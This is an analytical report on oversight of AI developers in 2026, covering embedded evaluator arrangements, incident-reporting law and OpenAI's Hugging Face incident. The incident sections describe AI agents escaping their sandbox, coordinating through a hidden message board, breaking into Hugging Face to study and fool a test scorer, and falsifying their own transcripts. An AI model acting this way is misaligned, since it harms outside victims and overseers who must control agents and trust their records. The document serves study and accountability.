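A duty to follow a published framework binds a developer only to what the framework contains. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company's "frontier compliance framework", written alongside its scaling policy, had no binding provisions on internal use of models. In a reply reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the company's record as one of costly commitments to safety and mentioned that it had argued for a stronger SB 53. According to thezvi, he defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable to want when the technology changes every few months, but outsiders need firm commitments most on internal use, because they cannot observe it.

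Illinois's SB 315 requires audits as well as disclosure, but the audit requirement starts only in 2028. A federal law could override state rules before then. Anthropic's draft of such a law, which leaked in the autumn of 2026, would have replaced significant parts of those rules.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI developers admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company with continuing access to its systems and records. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same that day. On 29 September President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and the quoted phrase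 does not specify how much the auditor will see or what it may publish.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

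UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may describe the removals and say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. The resident inspectors at Pantex are similar, but they are legally entitled to information, whereas METR has access only as long as the company continues to consent.

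The November report on acceleration did not use the October terms because, McCandlish explained, the work had begun earlier and was separate from the embedding. Under those terms, Anthropic should find it harder to remove an internal survey or an estimate of the speed-up just because it is not public. But some causes of the speed-up may still count as protected details of Anthropic's models, so METR's first reports as an embedded evaluator will show how narrow the exceptions are.

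OpenAI started with a smaller trial, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring agents from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that their devices never left the building. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI later told the evaluators it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but they had not verified this.

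On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo published its terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess these claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
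- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

No outsider could test the third claim on a released model, because the evidence is in OpenAI's own logs. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

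| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can remove | Can they disclose the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Code, documents and some technical staff | Sensitive information, from a summary | No |
| METR's acceleration study at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Yes |
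| METR embedded at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Tools similar to those of the company's own risk assessors | Only listed kinds of information | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and researchers | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, with their effect on the conclusions |

thezvi argues that OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, because each assessor receives only what OpenAI considers necessary for its evaluation. The criticism is fair as a reading of the promise. A narrower assignment can still produce good evidence, and the disclosure terms are much better than those of the summer trial. But an evaluator who can look only where the assignment leads is less likely to come across a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

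By December 2026, Anthropic had given one evaluator continuing access, and OpenAI had signed up four evaluators for a first phase. If Apollo's four months began with the signing, they will end in March 2027. The other companies that signed the accord promised to work with an auditor, but that promise alone does not give an auditor either kind of access.

### How much assurance each kind of access gives

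*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system through the interface that ordinary software developers use, with a little non-public information. The second takes at least several months. Auditors can examine some of the system's internals, test it without its safeguards, and read unredacted safety cases, samples of training logs and records of past incidents. They also interview staff across several departments. The third and fourth levels require still more access and give auditors more confidence in their conclusions.

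METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic resembles the second level in some ways, because it included extensive internal data and interviews. But METR examined one question about the pace of research and did not audit the company's safety practices as a whole. Its reviews of the sabotage reports were narrower and depended mainly on reading an argument and asking questions about it.

These levels measure how confident the auditor can be. The public's position can be quite different. In the November report, METR had to withhold most of its best evidence, although it had learned much more about Anthropic than in its earlier reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is an encouraging contrast. METR could state that, except where the text noted otherwise, nothing redacted had been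 important to its conclusions, so readers can at least judge its argument on the published evidence.

### Who pays, and who dares to talk

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it free access to their models. This creates a weaker conflict of interest than a fee would, although much of METR's work would be impossible if companies stopped cooperating.

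Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator had a more obvious conflict. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture and would pay for the work, which Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead. Anthropic and Accenture had run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. Faculty's staff may be honest, but if the relationship soured, Accenture would stand to lose its other business with Anthropic as well as the audit fee. When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, METR was the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

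Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the employees shared. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators will learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

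David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned at about the same time. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules would not be sufficient unless their culture changed too.

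## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they became known

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, a connection it had made only the day before.

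The public record of the incident is unusually full. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two documents published on 26 August: OpenAI's 37-page account and a 91-page investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Together they show what OpenAI's staff noticed and when, which outsiders can rarely find out about an accident inside an AI developer.

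### Missed warnings

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But the agents could fetch software packages through a shared internal service called Artifactory, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another there.

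According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left the first such note on 12 May, asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

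A week later the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. Agents had a new message board by the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. This is plausible. Sandia's engineers similarly lacked accident data that the armed services had not passed on. But OpenAI's responders had identified the message board just eight days before they investigated the outage. The company's summary mentions what the internal team saw in May, but its timeline omits the 27 June alert, which appears only in the longer technical report. Axios reported the missed warnings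 the same day under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert led OpenAI's security staff to files that the agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face passwords and access keys, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

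| Event | When OpenAI's staff noticed | Notice to others affected | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use Artifactory as a message board, from 12 May | Late May (one team), 27 June (responders) | None needed for the notes themselves | 5 August, from OpenAI |
| Agents take administrator control of Artifactory, 26 June | 5 July | 6 July, to the software's maker, about the flaw | By 26 August, from OpenAI |
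| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had detected the attack itself | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Agents take control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, 19 July | 19 July | None needed, as the computers were OpenAI's | By 5 August, from OpenAI |

OpenAI published within a day of making the connection. The public learned whose agents were responsible ten days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after the first sighting of the message board. Most of the delay came before OpenAI understood what it was seeing, so a rule that only punished late publication would not have helped much.

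Hugging Face could disclose the attack first because it had its own records. The public had no source other than OpenAI for what happened inside the company. OpenAI might have disclosed the June compromise of Artifactory without outside pressure, but journalists and a victim were already asking questions by the time it did.

Hugging Face had already been affected on 26 May, when agents in an unrelated training run found six access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The agents used one to set up a relay to the internet on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. It described the episode publicly three months later, in the technical report.

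Other developers had accidents too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR pointed to similar cases that Anthropic had reported, and METR had itself documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. The Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest at least three months late, including any time that passed before Anthropic noticed.

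### What the investigators received

On 29 July METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. This was separate from the trial in which the two groups examined OpenAI's monitoring system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two investigators from METR and one from Redwood spent six days working at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received a copy of the message board and a growing set of transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

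| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Too little time and too many doubts about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | About 285 | The transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
| 15 to 16 August | About 1,300 | The transcripts were nearly complete |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. On the second visit they could trace only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a set chosen by a simple, transparent search.

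On the last visit, the investigators traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents in their set and concluded that those agents had produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. This is a reasonable best estimate, but the result is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with almost 5% of messages coming from agents outside the set, so the sample supports only about "at least 95%". Gaps in some of the transcripts reduced the activity the investigators could read to a bit over 90%.

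The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the extra records, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to make it look as if one command had run when another had. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but a skilful fake would be harder to spot. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published a report based on less than a third of the activity, and it would have missed the falsification.

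OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some background on how it had trained and used the main model. METR said that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

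The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them computing credits worth about $400,000 for the analysis. They stood by their conclusions but admitted that some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating redactions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

Readers disagreed about whether the investigation was independent. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader objected that OpenAI had broad editorial control and could choose not to invite the investigators next time. This reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American transport accidents. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return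 for more data. Both points are fair. OpenAI's power to cut text did not prevent an embarrassing report, but its choice of questions kept some of the most important matters out of the report.

### What changed in OpenAI's account

In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The investigators found a different motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood, that this took under four hours.

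The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn about the scorer in order to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents obtained their flags, so they could have submitted them and passed.

OpenAI's first explanation was incomplete but partly right. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, though the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. The motive matters for prevention because a developer could stop agents from stealing answers by hiding them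 better, but these agents kept going even though they already had the answers.

OpenAI's announcement also did not mention the message board. OpenAI later said that responders had disabled 311 storage areas used for the board in the first hours of 20 July, the day before the announcement. The responders may not yet have understood what they were shutting down, and OpenAI described its findings as preliminary. But a reader in July would have pictured two models misbehaving, whereas METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

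A week after the announcement, OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. No published evidence contradicts this. But in its technical report a month later, OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July another internal model had used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator control of Artifactory. That model was not meant for release and had different later training, but it belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release. The July statement was accurate because it covered only Hugging Face, much as it was accurate to call the Goldsboro bombs "unarmed". A customer would have learned more from the later disclosure about whether Astra might behave this way.

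### What nobody outside could check

The investigators could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. METR and Redwood also agreed not to examine several other matters:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- what the agents would have done in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the agents had got into its systems
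- whether OpenAI had investigated properly

They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word for its most reassuring claims. One is that the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. That may be true, but the reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A hundredfold drop could take the failure rate from one in ten to one in a thousand, or from one in a thousand to one in 100,000.

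The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Many ran to millions of words, and the investigators could not have read everything themselves in the time they had. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose own agents had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case it summarised an agent's attempt to insert malicious code without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in its work, but were not confident that they would have noticed them.

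### When a developer must report an accident

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
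- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour

A catastrophic risk here is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

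The first three kinds require actual harm, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would have to fall under the fourth. OpenAI could argue, citing METR's findings, that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The state could answer that the agents also evaded OpenAI's security checks, and that the test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the attack qualifies, which is a weakness in a law meant to cover dangerous AI accidents.

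The Pentagon's list of nuclear accidents also left out near misses. The notes in Artifactory in May were a near miss, and they would have been more useful to an overseer than a report after the attack. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. If companies kept these logs, a regulator could ask to see them.

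The deadline also depends on when a developer discovers an incident. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a report would have been due on 4 August. Had the alert of 27 June counted as discovery, the report would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. But what the responders saw in June almost certainly did not meet the definition, and no deadline applies if a company fails to recognise an incident.

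The public does not see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Officials may still pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year. Outsiders may learn from it how many incidents developers reported, but not which companies had them.

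Other rules set shorter deadlines, and New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice must send the AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, or within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These reports also go to officials, not the public. They could still help the public indirectly, because an official with the private report can notice when a company's announcement leaves something out.

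### Employees who want to warn someone

OpenAI's internal team saw the message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 would give some protection to an employee who thought the company was taking too little notice of such a warning. Developers may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also offer a way to report anonymously inside the company and give the person who reported monthly updates on their response.

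This protection is narrow in three ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across the notes by chance might not qualify. The employee must also reasonably believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In May the agents were mostly asking one another for files, which would have been hard to connect with 50 deaths. Finally, the law's list of recipients leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, the people most likely to make a warning public.

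The last omission is relevant to the dispute over whether contact with outside evaluators led to OpenAI's dismissals in October. A wider California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government, but it does not help someone whose employer has behaved dangerously without breaking any law. Companies have a legitimate interest in deciding who may share the details of their models, but legislators could respect that interest and still add approved evaluators to the list, on condition that the evaluators keep technical secrets confidential.

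### How long silence can be justified

There are good reasons not to publish everything at once. On 19 July OpenAI's agents were still moving through its research systems. They had used flaws in software that other companies also run, and describing those flaws before the maker had a fix would have helped criminals. Victims need time to replace stolen passwords and keys. Early accounts can also be wrong; the investigators later found that their first transcripts covered less than a third of the activity.

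Each of these reasons stops applying at a different time, and none requires keeping an attack secret from its victims, who need to know at once. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Containment also seems to require little secrecy from the public. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after cutting the agents off, and OpenAI identified its models as responsible while it was still rebuilding the affected systems. Both could do so because disclosing that an attack happened and who was responsible does little to help an attacker repeat it.

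Technical details can reasonably wait longer. Security researchers commonly give a software maker up to 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it. OpenAI told Artifactory's maker about the first flaw on 6 July and named the software publicly on 28 July. A full explanation came on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. That delay seems reasonable because the investigators were still learning a lot in mid-August.

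None of this justifies waiting months to disclose that an accident occurred. A developer that wants to wait longer than a few days should have to tell a regulator which victim is still exposed or which flaw is still open, and publish once the victim is no longer exposed or the flaw is fixed.
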